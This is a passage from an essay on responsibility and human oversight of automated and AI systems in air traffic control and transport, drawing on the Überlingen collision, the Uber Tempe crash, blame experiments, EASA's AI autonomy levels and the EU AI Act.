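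Tracing is also easy to fake. An employer can name an "accountable manager" who signs off on a tool without understanding it. That manager expects to be blamed if there is an accident, but could not have prevented it.

### Blame and the nearest operator

Both philosophical accounts concern who *should* answer, while the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examines who gets blamed in practice. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

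One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor, so the operators judged it from a tank that stayed full, concluded there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Later accounts gave more weight to the control room's design and to managers who had put up with a troublesome filter for weeks.

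Formal rules can have the same effect. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computers do. Elish adds that an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails because taking over in those conditions is very hard, the autopilot has still worked as certified, and the only fault on record is the pilot's.

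Elish's evidence consists of a few famous accidents and their press coverage, which can't show how common the pattern is. Elish also describes an exception. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technicians had no way to know, the story became public only after months of inquiry, and newspapers blamed the computer. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when they can see that something is wrong and the accident becomes news immediately.

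The idea also doesn't show that an operator is blameless. Someone can be a convenient target and still have made a serious mistake.

### One controller at Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died, many of them schoolchildren. The Swiss company Skyguide was controlling both aircraft from its centre in Zurich. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the night's events in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

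Two controllers were on the night shift. One went to a lounge to rest at about 11:15 p.m., as controllers there had done for years with their managers' knowledge. The shift used to have three controllers, so two could work while the third took a break. Managers cut it to two because they were short of staff, but the long breaks continued.

The remaining controller had to work two radar screens with different scales and separate radio frequencies, and move between them to talk. One showed all of Zurich's airspace. The other was for a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen airport. Neither controller had expected that flight when the second controller left.

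Technicians were also working on the computers that night. Their work disabled the visual conflict alert, which would have come on about two and a half minutes before the collision, and nobody told the controller it was off. The work also cut the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres.

The Tupolev and the Boeing were both at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. Each carried TCAS, an airborne collision avoidance system that coordinates its instructions so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

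| Local time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:33:24 | An alert warns controllers at Karlsruhe, in Germany. They try 11 times to telephone Zurich |
| 11:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 11:34:49 | The Zurich controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 11:34:56 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
| 11:35:00 | An audible conflict alert sounds in Zurich, but nobody hears it |
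| 11:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
| 11:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending because of TCAS. The controller doesn't hear them |
| 11:35:32 | The aircraft collide at about 34,900 feet |

In the Tupolev's cockpit, a pilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that the TCAS alert was "climb". The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down." Both aircraft kept descending.

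The controller had authority and used it, but at least two of the four premises failed. The controller did not know that TCAS had also given the crews instructions, because the system reported them only in the cockpits. The radar picture did not show the Boeing descending until 11:35:12, and the BFU thought that by then no instruction was likely to prevent the collision safely. The pilots' rules on whether to obey TCAS or a controller were incomplete and partly contradicted each other, so for 36 seconds the crew had two authorities and no firm way to decide which took priority.

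TCAS did not learn in service and worked as its makers intended, so Matthias's gap doesn't appear here. The failure was in tracking. Everyone wanted the aircraft apart, and either the controller's instruction or the TCAS instructions would have served that aim if both crews had followed the same source. Instead, one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, and both aircraft descended. No part of the arrangement could detect the contradiction in time.

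### The managers on trial

The first causes the BFU lists are that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew descended against TCAS. The BFU also cites Skyguide's management, which had tolerated single-controller nights for years and had not made sure that controllers staffed every open workstation. Skyguide did not involve its risk manager in planning the technical work, so the risk manager never assessed the danger of doing it with one controller on duty.

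In February 2004 a man who had lost his family in the crash went to the controller's home and killed him. Swiss prosecutors later charged eight other Skyguide employees with negligent manslaughter. According to SKYbrary's *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* (2022), the court convicted four of them in September 2007. Three air traffic managers received suspended one-year prison sentences, and the leader of the maintenance project received a suspended fine. The court acquitted the controller who had been resting, a supervisor and two technical staff.

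The managers had denied guilt and blamed the controllers' conduct, much as Elish would predict. The judge, Rainer Hohler, rejected this. DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) reports that he found a night shift with one controller completely contrary to the principles of air traffic safety. The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* reports that he said none of the accused could excuse themselves "with the idea that another person could have prevented the disaster".

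A controller who overlooks a conflict and a manager who leaves that controller to work alone can each be fully answerable for what they did. People often make the mistake of treating responsibility as a fixed amount, so that holding the controller more responsible means holding the managers less responsible.

The verdict supports the view that managers can answer for a system. The managers in this case met much of the tracing condition, since they had known about the staffing for years and could have changed it. But prosecutors did not charge the head of Skyguide, partly because he had been unaware of the conditions in the control room. That is reasonable in criminal law, which requires knowledge or at least negligence. If criminal responsibility were the only kind that counted, though, senior managers would be safer the less they knew. Skyguide did face other kinds of responsibility. It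 settled with families out of court, and its head asked for forgiveness.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, and a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. It was the first known case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian.

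The NTSB published its full findings in November 2019. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour and was more than 100 metres away. The software classed her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the class, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the car's path. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians who crossed the road outside a marked crossing.

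The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before any emergency response, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking while Uber's software was driving. Elish notes that the Volvo's system would have been expected to stop the car in time.

The safety driver was looking down for most of the last six seconds. Police records indicated that a television programme was streaming on the driver's phone. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. They named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Until a few months before the crash, Uber had put two people in each car.

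Days after the crash, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and a judge imposed three years of supervised probation.

In both the Tempe and Überlingen cases, the employer had gone from two people at work to one, and a protective system was off at the critical moment. Swiss courts convicted managers after Überlingen, while in Arizona only the operator faced criminal charges. The comparison is imperfect because the legal systems differ and the Zurich controller died before the trial, so nobody knows whether prosecutors would have charged him too. He was also overloaded, whereas the Tempe operator had one task and, according to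 investigators, was neglecting it.

Elish wrote before the final findings and the plea, but the outcome fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. The driver's job fits it too, because watching a car that nearly always drives itself is much like Mackworth's clock test. The driver still had a choice about using the phone. It can be fair to hold the driver responsible for that choice and Uber responsible for a safety plan that relied on one person's unbroken attention, but criminal law dealt only with the driver's choice.

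Tracing leads to a clearer verdict on Uber than Matthias's account does. Uber's staff had chosen the one-second delay and disabled the brakes, and they could have known how the software handled pedestrians. The knowledge was inside the company, so there was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes. But no one seems to have considered these choices together and felt answerable for the result.

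### Experiments on blame

For *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants to assign blame in invented cases where one driver steered a car and a second could step in. Either driver could be a person or a machine. When only one of them made an error that killed a pedestrian, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. Both made errors in the Tempe crash, where the software misjudged a pedestrian and the driver wasn't looking.

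This directly supports Elish's claim but also narrows it, because people blame the human more readily when the human has made some mistake. That will be true of most accidents that investigators examine closely.

In an experiment by Kevin Tobia and colleagues (2021), 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Giving the standard dose protected the doctor when the AI had recommended it, but brought no similar protection when the doctor had rejected advice to give an unusual dose.

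Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) had 1,334 people act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 56 per cent sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, and 50 per cent when an AI had also missed the bleed. The share was about 73 per cent when the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed.

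These participants read short descriptions and none of them judged a controller, so the percentages won't carry over to controllers. The direction of the effect still matters for the approval argument, because it suggests that refusing an AI's advice can carry a legal penalty. Someone who wrongly overrules the AI has to explain why they rejected a recorded warning, whereas someone who wrongly agrees with it can say that the AI made the same mistake.

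If one alert in 100 is real, a person who dismisses all 100 is right 99 times, but jurors see only the case that went wrong. Bernstein and colleagues found that telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them less inclined to side with the patient. A controller who does not expect a court to hear about false alarms has a reason to accept doubtful advice, even when their own judgement is better.

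## Rules and arrangements that keep a person in charge

A controller who fears blame for refusing an AI's advice needs to know beforehand which decisions are theirs to make. Employers can specify this in writing, and regulators can require them to. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first guidance on the subject in December 2021 and has since developed a scale that classifies AI systems by how much authority they take from their users.

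### Seven steps from information to automation

In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The scale builds on the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues described. The table includes Level 0, which EASA now also lists.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does | Person's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it | Unaffected |
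| 1A | Helps someone take in or analyse information | Decides and acts | Full |
| 1B | Helps someone choose what to do | Decides and acts | Full |
| 2A | Acts, and may decide under the person's direction | Can check every decision and stop every action | Full |
| 2B | Makes some decisions by itself | Keeps a shared picture with the AI and can stop every action | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Steps in when an alert calls for it | Limited |
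| 3B | Decides and acts | Nobody is involved | None |

A machine-learning conflict detection tool that only marks pairs of aircraft is at Level 1A, because it doesn't suggest what to do. A tool that suggests "turn right 20 degrees" is at Level 1B. Even a single suggestion counts as help with a choice, since the controller can accept or change it. The experimental remote tower assistant, which takes certain actions unless the controller vetoes them, is at least at Level 2A, and at Level 2B if it makes some decisions that the controller doesn't direct. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt.

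A system's most autonomous function determines its level. An assistant that mostly displays information but sends one routine instruction a day by itself is a Level 2 system all day.

The machine begins to act at Level 2A, but the person doesn't give up any authority until Level 2B. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* also places the critical threshold at 2B, because a 2B system could take the initiative and negotiate with the person using it, which would be unlike anything in today's cockpits. At Level 3A, the person can also no longer intervene in everything the system does. EASA's example is an operator who watches a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert.

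EASA holds that the person remains accountable throughout Level 2 and that only Level 3 requires new thinking about who is accountable for what. A controller using a 2B system would therefore have only partial authority but the same accountability as now. This is fair if the controller can notice a bad decision by the system in time to stop it. Otherwise, the controller is in the position Elish describes, where the nearest operator takes the blame.

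Neither Parasuraman and colleagues' scale nor EASA's levels account for how much time the person has to check a suggestion. EASA addresses this separately by asking that explanations reach the user "with appropriate timing".

### What EASA asks for, and what is in force

Under the 2024 concept paper, a company seeking approval for an AI system has to list its intended users, with their responsibilities and expected training. The company also has to specify which tasks belong to the person and which to the system, and describe situations in which the system performs badly. It should involve users' representatives from planning through approval, and document how it took their views into account.

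EASA will not at first accept machine learning in air traffic management software that needs either of the two highest levels of assurance. Developers must also freeze the model before approval so that it can't keep learning in service, which rules out, at least for now, the kind of machine that Matthias worried about.

None of this guidance is binding. On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal for AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal, due in 2026, would apply those standards to particular fields of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The comment period for the first proposal closed in March 2026. As of 10 September, EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares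 for More AI in the Cockpit*.

EASA released a new draft of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) said the draft adds Level 3, along with reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge and logic. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, explains that EASA still distinguishes symbolic AI from traditional programs in which a person wrote every rule. Hawk, the Bluebird agent with hand-written rules, might therefore fall outside the scale even though it can run a whole simulated sector. The ordinary regulations for software would still apply to it.

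The draft also describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate automatic system does the monitoring. Using a machine for this seems consistent with the views of Fitts and colleagues, but someone still has to decide what it monitors for and check that it works.

European air traffic providers must already assess the safety of any change to their "functional system", which EU law defines as a combination of procedures, human resources and equipment. So if a provider introduces an AI tool and merges two sectors at the same time, a proper assessment has to cover the merger as well as the software.

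### Is a busy controller an independent check?

How much evidence a tool needs depends partly on how its output is checked. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) proposed that a tool may not need formal qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If people rely on the output without such a check, the evidence should match the risk.

The principle concerns tools that approved organisations use. It suits a program that drafts a maintenance schedule for an engineer to check line by line. A supplier might be tempted to extend it to a tool that suggests instructions to controllers, arguing that a controller approves each one.

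A busy controller usually fails both parts of the test. The controller in the earlier example had time to check only 13 of 30 suggestions, so the verification wasn't full. Verification also isn't independent if the controller sees the AI's suggestion before looking at the traffic, or if the controller and the AI rely on the same faulty data.

The difference affects how good the tool has to be. If a regulator sets a limit on how often an unsafe instruction may reach an aircraft,

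highest acceptable error rate for the tool = limit ÷ share of the tool's errors that the controller misses.

Suppose the limit is 1 undetected error in 100,000 instructions. If the controller misses 10 per cent of the tool's errors, the tool can make 1 error in 10,000 instructions. If a controller busy with heavy traffic misses 60 per cent, the tool can make only 1 in 60,000. A tool that makes 1 error in 10,000 would therefore exceed the limit sixfold in heavy traffic.

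A regulator should credit human monitoring only with the share of errors that controllers catch at their busiest, as measured in a simulator. A second program that uses different data may deserve more credit, because its checking doesn't become less thorough when traffic rises. EASA similarly warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

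### The EU AI Act

The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, divides the duty of oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 is addressed to the supplier, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
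- interpret its output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it has done;
- stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

Two of these measures need care in air traffic control. Making people aware of over-reliance does limited good, since participants in a study by Skitka and colleagues overlooked just as many unflagged events after being warned about it. Stopping the software is safe only if the AI has left every aircraft on a path that gives the controller time to take over, because the aircraft keep flying.

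Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before introducing it in the workplace.

The Act applies to aviation indirectly. Article 108 amends European aviation law so that new rules on AI safety components must take account of Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. Before the Act passed, EASA expected this requirement to cover airworthiness, air traffic management and drones (*Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0*, 2023). EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to Section 2.

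Section 2 contains the design duties in Article 14 but not the employer duties in Article 26, so only the design duties pass into aviation rules by this route. EASA itself would have to write any legal duty for a tower to give its controllers the time and authority to oversee an AI. Its draft guidance does include provisions for organisations and staff competence.

The EU has postponed its main rules on high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including some in critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for systems that act as safety components under the EU's product laws. Pala's *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (2026) reports that the Council completed the adoption on 29 June 2026. A control centre cannot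 tell from these dates alone when its tools must comply, because that depends on when the aviation rules are ready.

### The American approach

The FAA's main safeguard for SMART is that its own staff review the suggestions. SMART would be at Level 1B on EASA's scale, since it helps people choose what to do and leaves the action to them.

An EASA-style application for SMART would have to state what local managers are expected to check, what training they need and what happens when the forecasts are poor. It would also have to record how users shaped the design, which would be difficult if, as the controllers' union says, the union took no part in it. Members of Congress asked the FAA for much of this information after the launch.

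The comparison favors Europe less than it appears to, because EASA's requirements aren't yet in force and they scale with risk. A planning tool would face lighter demands than one that helps keep aircraft apart. Staff review may be an adequate safeguard for planning, though the FAA has yet to show that it works. It would be a much weaker safeguard for a tool that gave a controller suggestions when traffic was heavy.

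### Following one slow climb through the oversight framework

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity, so someone has to be given the task, the training and a place in the organisation to do it. They divide it into three layers. In real-time oversight, people deal with single outputs. In systemic oversight, they look for patterns and change the system, and in compliance oversight, they enforce rules and contracts. People in each layer monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene.

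In air traffic control, one of the worked examples, controllers and their supervisors provide real-time oversight as part of their ordinary work. An invented case shows how the steps fit together.

An AI tool recommends that an aircraft climb from 28,000 to 34,000 feet to pass 1,000 feet above another aircraft at 33,000. The two will come within 5 miles of each other in three minutes, so the first must climb at 2,000 feet per minute. It is heavy and manages only 1,500, so after three minutes it will be at 32,500 feet, only 500 feet below the other.

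1. **Monitor.** After one minute, the aircraft is at 29,500 feet when it should be at 30,000. The controller must have this information, notice it and interpret it correctly. If the screen shows the planned level but not the height the tool expects at each moment, the controller has to work out the shortfall unaided.
2. **Assess the risk.** The controller considers how the climb will end, how reliable the tool has been lately and how much attention the rest of the sector needs.
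3. **Decide.** Gaube and colleagues list the options: accept the recommendation, override it, modify it, ask a pilot or colleague, switch off the function, or pass the problem to technical staff. Here the controller can modify it by stopping the climb at 32,000 feet.
4. **Intervene.** The controller needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action has to be possible. The aircraft will pass 32,000 feet after 2 minutes 40 seconds. If the instruction and the pilot's response take 20 seconds, the controller has to speak by 2 minutes 20 seconds.

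The controller stops the climb and the aircraft stay apart. The work then passes to the systemic layer. Engineers replay the event from logs that show the climb rate and wind the tool assumed, and they find that the tool overestimates the climb rate of every heavily loaded aircraft of that type. The developers retrain it, and supervisors switch off its recommendations for such climbs until the retraining is finished. In the compliance layer, an officer can demand proof that the new version works and suspend the tool if there is none.

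The second and third layers depend on someone reporting the first event. No separation was lost, so a system that counts only safety incidents would not record it.

Gaube and colleagues developed the framework at a research seminar and tried it by filling in a template for four fields. In hiring, this revealed a possible gap in oversight, because two official overseers might each leave a decision to the other. This written exercise doesn't show that organisations that use the template have fewer accidents, although Gaube and colleagues say effectiveness should be judged by reduced harm.

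They say oversight in air traffic control could fail because of heavy workload or unclear responsibilities between controller and supervisor. Both played a part in the Washington collision. They also call infeasible oversight "almost unheard of" in the field, because backup systems let aircraft land if the main ones become unusable. That is too optimistic, since effective oversight was hardly possible on the night of the Überlingen collision, although the control centre was still operating.

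### Who decides, and how many suggestions

Assigning authority in writing takes fewer resources than any other arrangement. For each task, the employer states who decides, who may overrule them and which instruction to follow if two conflict. The evidence comes from accidents rather than trials. At Überlingen, a clear rule on whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller might have prevented the collision, even though it would not have reduced the controller's workload.

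The document has to match how people actually do the work. If it leaves the supervisor to decide when to split two positions, it should also cover what happens when the supervisor has been on duty for four hours or is working a position too.

An employer can also limit the number of suggestions. For the controller in the earlier example, who needs 90 seconds for each check, the limit would be 13 an hour. But five suggestions in three minutes would take seven and a half minutes to check, so the limit should apply to shorter periods, such as two in any ten minutes. At the peak, when the controller has no time to spare, the limit should be zero.

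A limit on the number of suggestions suits those that save time or fuel. It would be dangerous for conflict alerts, because the program may hold back a real one. A limit also gives the program more influence, since it has to choose which suggestions to hold back. The evidence for a limit is indirect and mixed. Needless alarms seemed to slow nurses down but not en route controllers. An employer could find the right limit by adding wrong suggestions in a simulator and raising the rate until controllers begin to miss them.

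### What a log of overrides can show

Air traffic systems already record controllers' actions and voice communications, so recording each override takes little extra effort. Gaube and colleagues expect developers to study which recommendations people accept and reject. However, overrides reveal only the errors that people caught.

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions and controllers override 40. Replays show that 30 of those 40 would have been unsafe. Analysts then replay a random 200 of the 960 accepted suggestions and find 2 that were unsafe but did no harm. That implies about 10 unsafe suggestions among all 960, so the controllers caught 30 of an estimated 40 unsafe suggestions in total. The estimate is rough because it rests on two cases, but without the sample nobody would know that controllers had accepted any unsafe suggestions.

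The log should also show how long each suggestion was on the screen before the controller accepted it. Thirty suggestions accepted after one second each are evidence that the job leaves no time to check. If managers blame the controller for these quick approvals, staff will learn to wait ten seconds before pressing the button.

### Practice, spare staff and a part in the design

Practising without the AI is a sensible precaution, though the colonoscopy studies don't settle whether practice preserves skills. The argument for basing staffing and traffic limits on what controllers can handle with the AI off is mainly arithmetic, and a control centre could check it with simulator tests like NuScale's.

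Operators can help with design because they notice things developers don't, as controllers did when they watched Hawk. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes European simulations in which licensed pilots and controllers tried early prototypes. This evidence shows that operators can find faults, but not that their involvement makes a finished system safer. People who help design a tool also come to know it unusually well, so the employer should test it with colleagues who didn't help design it.

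### Reporting honest mistakes

The systemic layer depends on controllers being willing to write "I approved it without reading it", which they won't do if they could lose their jobs for it. Aviation addresses this with *just culture*, in which staff aren't punished for honest mistakes in keeping with their training and experience, but are still accountable for gross negligence and deliberate violations.

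In the EU, Regulation 376/2014 puts this principle into law. Staff must report certain events, and employers may not use a report against the person who made it, except in cases of wilful misconduct or very serious disregard of an obvious risk. *The European Aviation Safety Programme 2022 Third Edition* (European Commission, 2022) describes the regulation as part of a move to a more proactive, evidence-based approach to safety.

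Denmark provides evidence that such rules affect reporting. In 2001 it introduced a compulsory, confidential and non-punitive reporting system for air traffic control. Reports to the Danish provider rose from about 15 in the year before to more than 900 in the year after. Compulsion may explain some of the rise, and more reports don't in themselves mean fewer accidents, but an organisation needs more than 15 reports a year to correct patterns of error.

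These rules restrain employers more than they restrain criminal courts, so they would not necessarily have protected anyone after Überlingen. AI also makes it harder to tell an honest mistake from negligence. A controller who approves one suggestion unread during a rush has probably made an honest mistake, but one who does so all day in light traffic may be negligent, unless the employer knew about the habit and welcomed the speed. Employers should decide how to treat such cases before the first report arrives.

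### When rules become paperwork

All the arrangements described so far produce documents, but an organisation can produce those documents without putting the arrangements into practice. EASA's 2024 concept paper is 283 pages long, and the Eurocontrol work on human-AI teaming adds 165 human-factors requirements. A company could record three meetings with controllers, change nothing and still have records showing that it involved users. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, and well-kept records make that illusion more convincing.

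Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports that companies are considering whether compliance could slow development or weaken their competitive position. Large suppliers can spread the cost of compliance over many customers more easily than small ones.

Regulators can answer part of this objection by requiring results. If a rule requires only that "the controller shall monitor the system", an employer may comply by adding a sentence to a manual. Requiring that "controllers shall catch at least 80 per cent of inserted errors in peak traffic" means running an exercise that the controllers can fail. Employers might train staff for the test, so the inspectors should choose the errors and keep them secret. Documents are still useful. The Überlingen managers were easier to hold responsible because investigators could show what they had known and tolerated.

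### When oversight costs lives

Strict oversight can also reduce safety. For example, a program that detects a vehicle about to enter a runway in front of a landing aircraft could warn the driver directly or wait for a controller to approve the warning. Suppose direct warnings would prevent 9 out of 10 collisions, but the delay for approval would reduce this to 6. Approval would also block 200 false warnings a year, each of which would hold up a vehicle for a minute. Few people would accept three more collisions out of every 10 to avoid 200 minutes of delay a year.

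The answer changes if the vehicle is already on the runway, because stopping there could cause the collision. People can settle this in advance by letting the program warn drivers only before they reach the runway, and they can review every warning afterwards. They would still control what the program does without having to approve each warning. This arrangement fits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control and the way pilots already follow TCAS.

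Certification has traditionally been based on what happens when a system fails, with no credit for accidents it prevents, but EASA has begun to change this. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the agency's June draft would let a system shown to improve safety qualify at one assurance level lower than it would otherwise need. The level could not fall below a fixed minimum or be reduced at all where failure could be catastrophic, and an EASA board would judge each case.

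That is a reasonable compromise, but it depends heavily on the estimate of the benefit, and the supplier has an interest in a high one. The draft would let companies collect data in shadow operation, where the system runs on real traffic without affecting it. This would show how many dangerous crossings the runway program detects and how often it is wrong, but not whether a driver who has just received permission to cross will obey a machine's voice. The airport would have to test that with real drivers on a closed runway.
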